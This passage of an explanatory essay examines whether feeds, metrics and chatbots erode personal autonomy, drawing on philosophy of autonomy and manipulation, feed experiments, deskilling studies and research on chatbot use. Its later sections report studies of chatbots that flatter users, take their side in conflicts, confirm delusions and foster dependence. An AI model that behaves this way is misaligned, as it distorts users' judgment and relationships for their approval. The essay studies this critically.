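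The most serious limitation of all these trials is that they changed only a few people's feeds. Suppose a politician writes angry posts because engagement ranking shows them to more people. If a researcher gives one of his followers a chronological feed, she will still see angry posts, because he is still writing for the millions whose feeds have not changed. Her friends will also still tell her what they read in theirs. Milli and colleagues note that ranking can change what people post, so that over time even a chronological feed comes to reflect the algorithm. Evidence that political parties became more negative after Facebook changed its formula in 2018 suggests that such an effect is possible. To measure it, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole country, or at least a fairly self-contained community, and compare it with others where the feed stayed the same.

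### Users who wish a platform did not exist

The same limitation affects estimates of how much people value social media. An economist might ask a student how much she would have to be paid to give up TikTok for a month, and treat her answer as the value she gets from it. But part of that amount would compensate her for being the only one of her friends not on it.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students about deactivating their accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while other students stayed. When the plan was for the other students at their university to deactivate too, users were willing to pay for it, on average $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

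Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. It has the same structure as Braess's paradox, in which all the drivers would be better off without the new road. A student who spends an hour a day on TikTok is making a sensible choice, given that her friends are there, and she may have perfect self-control. But neither her engagement nor a survey asking whether she enjoyed each video would show that she would prefer everyone at her university to quit TikTok.

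These answers came from students, who may depend on social media for their social lives more than older people do. The students also had to imagine a month in which everybody left, which none of them had experienced, and some may have overestimated how pleasant it would be. The trap can arise without a ranking algorithm, since people can feel left out of a group chat. Better recommendations may make the trap harder to escape by keeping more of a student's friends on the app for longer, but the experiment did not test this.

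### The case that users choose what they see

Sceptics can accept most of these results and still doubt that feeds have done much damage to politics, partly because American polarisation had been growing for more than twenty years before Facebook existed. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, chiefly the elderly. Affective polarisation fell in several other rich countries that adopted the same platforms. Social media may have added to American polarisation since 2012, but it is unlikely to have started it.

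Complete echo chambers are also less common than people often think. According to Iyer's summary of the 2020 research, about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from sources that shared their politics. The typical user got about half from such sources, and much of that was not about politics.

The strongest evidence that people seek out what they see comes from YouTube. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other websites. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They examined whether the recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, as critics had long suspected. They built programs that first watched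 the same videos as a real person had. Some then continued to copy that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the programs that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than those that copied the person, and the gap was widest for people who watched the most partisan videos. For these viewers, the recommendations led towards more moderate videos, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

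This is good evidence against the claim that recommendations generally push people to extremes. It is weaker evidence that feeds have no influence, because a program has no opinions to change and the real people's tastes may already have reflected years of recommendations. The trial by Gauthier and colleagues shows how a feed can influence what people choose. Participants who followed conservative activists did so by choice and presumably liked what they read, but many of them would not have come across those accounts in a chronological feed, which shows only what the people a user already follows post or repost.

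## What autonomy is, and how influence can violate it without intent

Most people who started following conservative activists in the trial by Gauthier and colleagues would probably call the choice their own. Whether they would be right depends on what makes a want or a choice one's own. According to premise A1 of the autonomy argument, autonomy requires options, attention and values that are one's own. The main philosophical accounts each support part of this premise but differ on which part matters most.

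### Agency, freedom of choice and welfare

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes several meanings of the word, including moral autonomy, autonomy as a right and personal autonomy. The argument about algorithms concerns personal autonomy.

Agency is less demanding than autonomy, since it only requires acting on purpose. A woman who opens a betting app, picks a horse and types in a stake is exercising agency, even if she resolved the night before to stop gambling.

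A person can have freedom of choice, meaning that nobody blocks their options, without having autonomy. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a chapter by the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, gives the hypothetical example of a woman who grew up in a closed religious community whose leaders restricted information. She has the money to leave and nobody would stop her. She does what she wants, but she formed her wants without knowing how else she might live.

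Autonomy also differs from welfare, because a person can be wronged as a self-governing agent without ending up worse off. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin by a judge who referred to risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. His sentence may have been the same as it would have been without the scores. Rubel and colleagues argue that the court still wronged him, because people should be subject only to systems they could reasonably endorse. By the same reasoning, a feed that made its users happier could still reduce their autonomy, and evidence that a feed makes people angry does not show that it reduces their autonomy.

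Losses of autonomy also vary in extent. An employee whose boss ignores her requests for different work lacks control over that part of her life but may still control the rest. Rubel and colleagues say she lacks local autonomy, as opposed to global autonomy. An evening lost to scrolling is also a local loss, and it would take many such evenings, or a change in what the person values, to make the loss global.

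### Endorsing one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. If he acts on the craving anyway, his will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants. Pomona College's teaching notes summarize this view of free will as being free to will what one wants to will. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's wants and either accept them or try to change them.

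On this account, the two men who click on the same casino advertisement have the same desire to bet and differ only in what they think of that desire, because one of them is trying to give up betting. A record of their clicks doesn't show this difference.

The weakness of Frankfurt's account is that a desire to have another desire may itself need endorsement, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by making a decisive commitment. He later answered that it is enough to be satisfied with one's motives, without restlessness or resistance. The later answer is awkward when applied to feeds, because a feed that suited its user perfectly would give her nothing to resist.

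Disapproving of a desire may not show a lack of autonomy either. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that all theories that base autonomy on endorsement have trouble with people whose alienation from their own motives is authentic. For example, a man might be embarrassed by his love of celebrity gossip, yet both the love and the embarrassment might be authentically his.

### Options and social conditions

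Joseph Raz set out a broader account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island who must spend every moment escaping a fierce animal. Neither has an adequate range of options, so neither is autonomous, whatever they think of their desires.

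Raz's island example is also the best reason for including attention in A1. The woman may be intelligent and know many ways to live, but the animal leaves her no time to consider any of them. Attention matters to autonomy because people need it to reflect and compare options. A feed that takes an hour a day interferes far less than the animal does, and how much depends on what the person would otherwise have done with the hour.

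Relational accounts pay more attention to other people. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) brought together feminist work on how people develop their values, and the ability to act on them, within families and communities. Almost every philosopher now accepts that social conditions help to cause autonomy. Marina Oshana goes further and makes them part of what autonomy is. She describes a woman who has thought carefully about her values and has happily chosen to be subservient to her husband. The woman has no say in important decisions and no skills or money with which to change her situation. On Frankfurt's account she seems autonomous, but Oshana says she is not, because she lacks the power to run her life. Oshana does count as autonomous a successful professional who longs for a life of deference but has never managed to live that way, even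 though this woman's life does not fit her deepest values.

Rubel and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their account has two parts:

- **Procedural independence.** The person can reason competently about her situation, and her values are authentic. They take their test of authenticity from John Christman, who asks whether she would feel alienated from her values if she reflected on them over time and in varied conditions, including on how she came to hold them.
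- **Substantive independence.** Her circumstances give her decent options, some financial security and protection from other people's arbitrary power.

Rubel and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute between Christman and Oshana, because the two usually condemn the same treatment for different reasons. If a woman grew up under oppression and accepts it, Oshana objects that she has no power to live otherwise, while Christman objects that she would probably reject her values if she understood their history. This approach is a sensible way to identify wrongs, but it helps less when parts of the account conflict. For example, Rubel and colleagues say that autonomy requires authenticity, yet elsewhere they treat authenticity as evidence of autonomy that is neither necessary nor sufficient.

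### Wants that shrink to fit what is on offer

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. Rubel and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss keeps promoting others instead of her because her work is too useful to lose. She comes to think that the management jobs were never attractive. She may sincerely endorse this preference, so asking her whether she endorses it will not reveal the problem.

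Elster also suggested how to tell adaptation from learning. A person who has tried a management job and disliked it will keep her opinion if someone offers her another. If she stopped wanting such a job only because she couldn't get one, an offer is likely to revive the desire.

A feed can produce something similar. Suppose a man used to enjoy long documentaries, but his feed shows him only short clips, and after a year he says that documentaries bore him. If he then becomes absorbed in one on a long flight, his preference had probably adapted to the feed. The comparison with the fox is imperfect, because the fox could not reach the grapes, while the man could have searched for a documentary at any time. Elster's idea also doesn't cover someone who never learned that documentaries exist, since she had no want to give up. She knows of fewer options, a loss that Raz's account captures better.

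Feeds also create new wants, and these are harder to judge than wants that have shrunk.

### A taste formed by a feed

Suppose Ines, at 19, watched mostly cooking videos. Her feed showed her a weightlifting video, she watched it to the end, and the feed showed her more. Three years later she trains five days a week and hopes to become a coach. She knows how the interest began and, having thought about it, is glad of it. The table compares this case with two variants. In the second case, she wishes she could lose interest in lifting but keeps being drawn back, although she has friends outside lifting and a good job. In the third, she is glad of the interest, but her whole income comes from posting videos on the app, whose owner can cut her off without giving a reason.

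| Account | Glad, and independent of the app | Wishes she could lose interest | Glad, but dependent on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Raz | Autonomous, unless the feed manipulated her | Doubtful, if the desire overwhelms her | Not autonomous, if she has no other decent way to earn a living |
| Oshana | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
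| Rubel and colleagues | Autonomous | Weak in procedural independence | Weak in substantive independence |

On all four accounts, the first Ines can count as autonomous. A critic may find this too lenient about the feed's influence, since the feed could also have supplied the standards by which she judges herself. Many of the lifting videos probably praised discipline and mocked people who give up. Her approval of her new life may then be as much a product of the feed as the life itself.

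An outside source cannot be enough to disqualify the want. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains, no one would have autonomy if it required people to create their own values from nothing. Ines's brother, for example, may love swimming because a teacher praised him when he was eight. To be autonomous, a person needs to be able to assess her desires critically, whatever their source.

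Dworkin originally required that this assessment also be independent, meaning not produced by manipulation or deception. Christman's test suggests how Ines might check. She would have to know that the feed showed her lifting videos because she kept watching them, and that nobody had considered whether lifting would be good for her. She would also need to think about it away from the app, perhaps after a few months without the videos and among people who don't lift. If she is still glad, the want is as much hers as her brother's is his. If her enthusiasm depends on daily encouragement, there is more reason for doubt.

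A want can therefore be a person's own even if a recommender produced it, so the preference shifts that researchers have measured in simulations are not necessarily losses of autonomy. But the assessment is hard to carry out, because many people never spend a month away from the app. Raz's and Dworkin's accounts also count Ines as autonomous only if the feed did not manipulate her, and that condition remains open.

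### Nudges and hypernudges

People are free to ignore most feeds and recommendations. In that respect, these resemble what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named a nudge in their 2008 book. A nudge uses the setting in which people choose to change their behaviour predictably, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers if it puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

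In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) argues that software has made nudging far more powerful. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either and accept a jolt or a slower journey. But the hump never changes and slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, whereas Google Maps recalculates and gives a new instruction when a driver misses a turn. A hypernudge is a set of nudges that software personalises and keeps revising in this way.

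Yeung describes three directions in which the data flow. The system adjusts the choices it offers a person to suit her behaviour and surroundings. It sends data back to the designer, who can use them for other purposes. It also adjusts to trends across the whole population, so one user's choices affect what another sees. The scale also differs, since a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

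Yeung's own example shows that power of this kind need not threaten autonomy. Drivers who have typed in an address want the app to keep correcting them, and an app that stopped after one missed turn would be less useful to them. Yeung is concerned about systems that steer people towards the designer's goals, as she says Google's search engine does when it promotes Google's own services.

A feed also differs from the cafeteria in what its operators intend. The cafeteria manager put the fruit at the front because she wanted people to eat fruit. The staff at the company that runs Ines's app wanted engagement, and the software selected lifting videos because they kept her engaged. Nobody at the company wanted her to take up weightlifting. If manipulation requires someone with a plan for the victim, it is hard to find a manipulator in her case.

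### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence on someone's decision that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as guilt, loneliness or the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind.

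They contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them by pointing out that summer evenings bring more customers and so more commission, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening their jobs. In all these cases the staff understand what she is doing and take it into account. If she manipulates them, they act, without realising it, on reasons she has planted, and lose some of their authorship of the decision.

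This view fits a company that secretly works out when a particular customer feels low and times its advertisements to match. It fits the autonomy argument less well, because Susser and colleagues hold that manipulative influence must be hidden on purpose. Suppose a feed learns from clicks that a lonely man responds to casino advertisements after midnight, and no employee knows this. The influence is hidden from him, but not on purpose, so on this view he has not been manipulated.

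Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is often visible. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a moderate Republican called Marianne knows that radicals on Twitter are trying to provoke her and believes that the algorithm favours such posts, but she still ends up resenting the left.

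Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer such cases by arguing that someone who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If she cannot resist it, she has been coerced, and if she could have resisted but gave in, she has acted on a bad reason. This is plausible for the daughter, who made a decision, but less so for Marianne, who never decided to feel resentful and still felt that way after learning where the feeling came from.

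Klenk also argues that the view wrongly makes manipulation depend on whether the target sees through it. On this view, a car salesman who appeals to a customer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she happens to see through the appeal, even though he did exactly what he does to everyone else. The view could then lead governments to teach the public to spot tricks when they should regulate the people who use them.

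### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. One party manipulates another if

1. it aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. it disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the other may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he changed "carelessness" to "indifference" because the old word suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent to whether their method helps the target see a good reason. The father believes that New York is dangerous, which would be a reason for his daughter to stay away, but he uses guilt without caring whether it helps her see that reason.

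To apply this to software, Klenk suggests asking why its designers chose a particular feature. A meditation app might send users reminders during the day. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why a pause would be worthwhile, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase engagement.

The second condition closely matches inward optimisation. The invented feed ranked an angry post above a notice about new bus routes. Its score did not measure whether a post showed the reader a reason to do anything. The feed would have ranked the angry post first whether the accusation against the café owner was true or false, as long as the predicted reactions were the same. A system that ranks only by such a score takes no account of reasons because of how it is built, whether or not anyone intends it.

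The first condition is harder to meet because it requires an aim, and a ranking formula has none. One solution is to assign the aim to the company. Its staff want users to click, use the feed to get those clicks, and have chosen a score that ignores reasons. They can then manipulate people without intending to, just as a driver can be careless without intending to be. Another solution is to let any non-accidental influence meet the condition. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* looks for manipulation within this broad category. A feed's influence on clicks belongs to it, since developers trained the feed to produce them.

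Either solution covers only the effects the system is built to produce. The myopic version of the news app is built to get today's click. If the reader also comes to believe a conspiracy theory, that belief is a side effect and does not count as manipulation under Klenk's definition. The planning version, by contrast, changes her beliefs as a means to more clicks. Some of the most worrying effects of feeds may therefore not be manipulation, even if they reduce autonomy.

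### Whether too much counts as manipulation

Klenk's definition covers much of ordinary life. Most shopkeepers arrange their windows to sell things, without minding whether the display shows passers-by a reason to buy. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making it a game is also indifferent in Klenk's sense. The feed is indifferent in the same sense when it shows a commuter the notice about bus routes, even though the notice gives him an excellent reason to change his route.

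Klenk accepts that a great many sales count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. This is consistent, but it departs from everyday speech, in which calling someone manipulative is already a criticism. On Klenk's view it is only a description, so a critic of algorithms needs a further argument to show that a particular case is bad.

By default, Uber's app lines up a driver's next passenger before the current trip has ended. Drivers can see this happening, so the influence is not hidden. If Uber chose the default without caring whether it helped drivers see a reason to take another trip, the default is manipulative by Klenk's definition. Yet *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* finds little wrong with it, because a driver who wants to reach a certain income may be glad not to have to keep accepting trips.

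The view may also count too many machines as manipulative. Klenk suggests that most artificial systems cannot understand what a reason is, which would make it hard for them to influence people without manipulating them. That was a fair description of ranking models, but current chatbots can explain the reasons for and against a decision in detail. Whether a chatbot is indifferent now depends more on its training. If it gives reasons only because users approve of answers that contain them, it would stop giving them once flattery earned more approval.

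Klenk's definition describes what an influencer does and leaves open how it affects the person influenced. A feed could be manipulative every time it ranks a post and still leave most of its users' autonomy intact, because its posts often happen to match reasons they already have. The commuter who reads about the new buses has lost no autonomy, but the same indifferent ranking shows a man who is trying to give up betting a casino advertisement that works against a reason he has already thought about and accepted.

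## Whether everyday algorithms reduce autonomy

An algorithm that takes no account of a person's reasons may still leave her in control of her life. Whether such systems reduce autonomy in practice depends on two empirical premises: that algorithms in daily use shape people's options, attention and values (A2), and that they do so without regard to people's reasons (A3). The most useful evidence concerns people who stop making judgments they used to make, people who adopt an app's score as their own goal, and people who ask chatbots what to do.

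### Judgment and practice

In *AI is killing choice and chance* (2021), an essay for The Conversation, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman of the University of Massachusetts Boston argue that predictive systems threaten people's ability to judge for themselves. They develop the argument in *AI and Phronesis* (2022). Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to work out the right thing to do in a particular situation.

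1. People acquire practical wisdom by making many ordinary judgments and learning from them.
2. Algorithms are taking over ordinary judgments, such as who should get a loan or where to send police officers.
3. People who no longer make these judgments get less practice.
4. So they gradually lose the ability to judge well, or never acquire it.

Premise A1 mentions options, attention and values but not ability. But Raz requires suitable mental abilities for autonomy, and Rubel and colleagues require competent reasoning. On either account, a person who lost her judgment would lose autonomy even if her options and values stayed the same.

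The step from 3 to 4 is the doubtful one. A loan officer who follows a computer's score loses practice at assessing borrowers, but she still has to deal with a difficult colleague and decide how to care for an ageing parent. Her general judgment would suffer only if algorithms took over most kinds of decision, or if assessing borrowers had been making her wiser about colleagues and parents. Aristotle's account gives some reason to think it had. But research on training usually finds that practice at one task does little to improve performance on very different ones, which suggests that losing that practice would also do limited damage.

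Eisikovits and Feldman worry that people who rely on algorithmic recommendations will come across fewer things by chance and that their past choices will limit their future ones. They also think that human rights might be harder to defend if people become more predictable, because those rights rest on the idea of people as unpredictable and self-governing. But unpredictability is a poor sign of autonomy. A woman who always keeps her promises is easy to predict, yet she governs herself at least as well as a man who picks his career by tossing a coin. Chance matters to autonomy mainly because it exposes people to options they would not have looked for.

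### Doctors who had got used to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to point them out. As part of a larger trial, the equipment switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

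| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and also suspected over-reliance.

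The bottom row does not fit this explanation well. A summary of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average, so doctors with unchanged skills and similar patients should have found adenomas in well over 28.4% of cases with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that those trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse at working without AI. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed places for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been examined.

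There are other reasons for caution. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. If they were only looking less carefully, they might recover quickly once they stopped expecting help. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials.

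Research on navigation has similar findings and similar weaknesses. In a 2008 study, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people find their way on foot with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after someone had walked the route with them. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the others, and they later drew less accurate maps than people who had been shown the way. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS most had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. When 13 of the drivers were retested three years later, those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. Thirteen people are too few to be conclusive, and something else about heavy users could explain the difference.

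Even a proven loss of skill need not be a loss of autonomy. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They have lost a skill, but they are no less able to see their situation accurately, decide what matters to them or act on it. A doctor who misses an adenoma has let her patient down, but she still runs her own life. A lost skill matters more to autonomy if it was itself a form of judgment, as Eisikovits and Feldman fear, or if losing it puts someone at the mercy of whoever provides the substitute. The colonoscopy and navigation studies did not test for either of these.

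### Taking a score as a goal

Algorithms can also affect what people value. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people with rich or half-formed values encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

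Suppose Helen buys a step counter because she wants to be fitter, which to her means a less stiff back, more energy and more time outdoors with friends. Her target is 10,000 steps a day. By seven one evening she has taken 7,000 steps and has time for one more activity.

| Activity | Steps counted | Good for her back | Time with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in the lake with a friend | 300 | Yes | Yes |
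| A stretching class | 200 | Yes | No |
| Walking up and down the hall | 3,000 | No | No |

Only walking the hall will get her to 10,000 steps. If she swims anyway, she is treating the count as a rough guide. If she walks the hall, she may still be in control. She may have found that she exercises only when she has a strict target, and she may check every few months whether her back is better and change the target if it isn't. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. The count has captured her values if she lets it decide what she does every evening and no longer asks what it was for.

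A survey could easily miss the change because, as Nguyen points out, people often describe their values as they did before, even while using a metric to judge whether they are living up to them. Helen might still say that she wants to be healthy, but count a week as healthy only if she reached her target every day. The hospital software that used cost as a proxy for illness had a similar flaw, which outsiders found by comparing costs with diagnoses. Helen is the person best placed to notice the error in her own case, but her standards have changed.

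Nguyen does not object to values that come from outside, which people normally adjust to suit themselves. A metric is harder to adjust because it has to work the same way for everyone. A company that sells a device to millions can easily count steps and compare them between users, but it has no such measure of Helen's stiff back or her pleasure in the lake.

The evidence that this happens is uneven. The holiday is an anecdote. Nguyen relies more on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who examined how a magazine's rankings changed American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often compared schools' missions and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that admitted them. Some had a practical reason, since employers also look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder thought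 most cared about rank for its own sake. The psychologist Jordan Etkin tested personal tracking more directly in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016). In her experiments, people who saw measurements of activities such as walking did more of them but enjoyed them less. This shows that measuring an activity can change how it feels, but not that it replaces people's values.

Value capture supports A2 if it is common. A3 is easy to accept here because a step counter records the walk in the hall whether or not it does Helen any good. It is harder to say whether she has lost autonomy. In the summary of an earlier talk on the subject, Nguyen (2021) says that people who internalise such metrics damage their own autonomy. Frankfurt's account does not support this claim if Helen is satisfied with her new goal, but Christman's test might support it if she would be dismayed to learn that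 she had given up swimming because her wristband did not count it.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can affect a decision even more directly, by telling someone what to think about it. In the main experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

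The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict. In one of them, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person, but flattery changed their judgment just as much in both cases, so labelling a chatbot as a machine may not protect its users.

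These results bear on A3 because the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and in a quarrel that point of view is usually the best reason to apologise. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so they seem not to have noticed the influence.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from the disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test with 1,099 people that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, users of the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This makes it less certain that flattery alone distorts people's judgment of a conflict. However,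 Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral answers as approval, so a neutral chatbot may also be mildly flattering.

The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest were not given a chatbot. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

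Evidence of dependence is also mixed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues found no significant effect from the kind of chatbot use they assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may be more inclined to use chatbots.

### What people ask chatbots to decide

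Experiments cannot show how often people hand over their judgment in ordinary life, so researchers need real conversations, which are usually private. For *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 52 Americans let software analyse about 140,000 messages from their past conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Another language model sorted the personal questions into two kinds. In the first, the user asks for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", which the researchers call using the chatbot as an oracle. In the second, the user asks what might make such criticism fair or unfair and reaches the verdict themselves.

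The share of personal questions in which people treated the chatbot as an oracle rose over time. At the average rate of increase, someone who asked half her personal questions this way would ask about 58% of them this way a year later. Oracle questions did not become a larger share of all messages, partly because people asked the chatbot less often to write personal messages for them. In a larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the overall share did not change significantly.

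The participants had underestimated how often they asked for verdicts, and many were unhappy when they found out and said they wanted to do it less. On Frankfurt's account, this is better evidence of lost autonomy than the numbers are, because these people did not endorse their own behavior. But the software described the two kinds of question to them as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. Also, only 52 of the 139 people who qualified completed the study, and those who asked for a verdict did not necessarily accept it.

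*Who's in Charge?* covers far more people, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The paper looked for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their values. One model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

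| Risk | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Replaced value judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot on moral questions | 0.01–0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

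The third column counts conversations that could have had the effect, because researchers who see only a conversation can rarely tell what the user values or does next. The last column counts conversations with signs that the effect had occurred. Some users, for example, sent a romantic message that the chatbot had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a decision never tell a chatbot about it. Most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret.

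Severe cases are therefore rare, at most about one conversation in 1,300 for each risk. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would still carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks were also much more common on some subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

The model's ratings are approximate. The researchers validated them by showing that over 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, so a "moderate" case that the model called "severe" would count as a success. Anthropic's staff were also using their own models to study their own product, although they published an unflattering result. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers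 could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or the mix of people who left ratings had changed.

The study also tests A3 directly. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. The researchers took one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to score several possible replies to users who were inviting the chatbot to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The score measured more than user approval, but it still did little to favour replies that left the decision to the user.

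### Custom, advertising and editors

One objection to the autonomy argument is that nobody ever formed their values alone. Parents, priests, advertisers and newspaper editors shaped what people wanted. People have also always asked others what to do, as when ancient Greeks travelled a long way to consult the oracle at Delphi.

Chatbots can leave less room for reflection than these older guides. Cheng and colleagues note in their paper on oracles that the answers at Delphi were ambiguous, so visitors had to work out for themselves what they meant. A coin toss can also help, because someone disappointed by the result learns what she wanted. A chatbot gives a specific, confident answer at any hour, and often one that agrees with the user. A newspaper editor prints the same front page for every reader, so readers can discuss it and complain about it, while a feed shows each person something different.

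The objection works on Frankfurt's account, where the origin of a desire does not matter as long as the person endorses it. It fails on Oshana's account, because a custom that leaves a woman without money or a say in decisions deprives her of autonomy however old it is, and an app that did the same would too. The objection is also weak on Raz's account, since advertisers who manipulated people in 1950 reduced their autonomy too.

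### Consent and the freedom to leave

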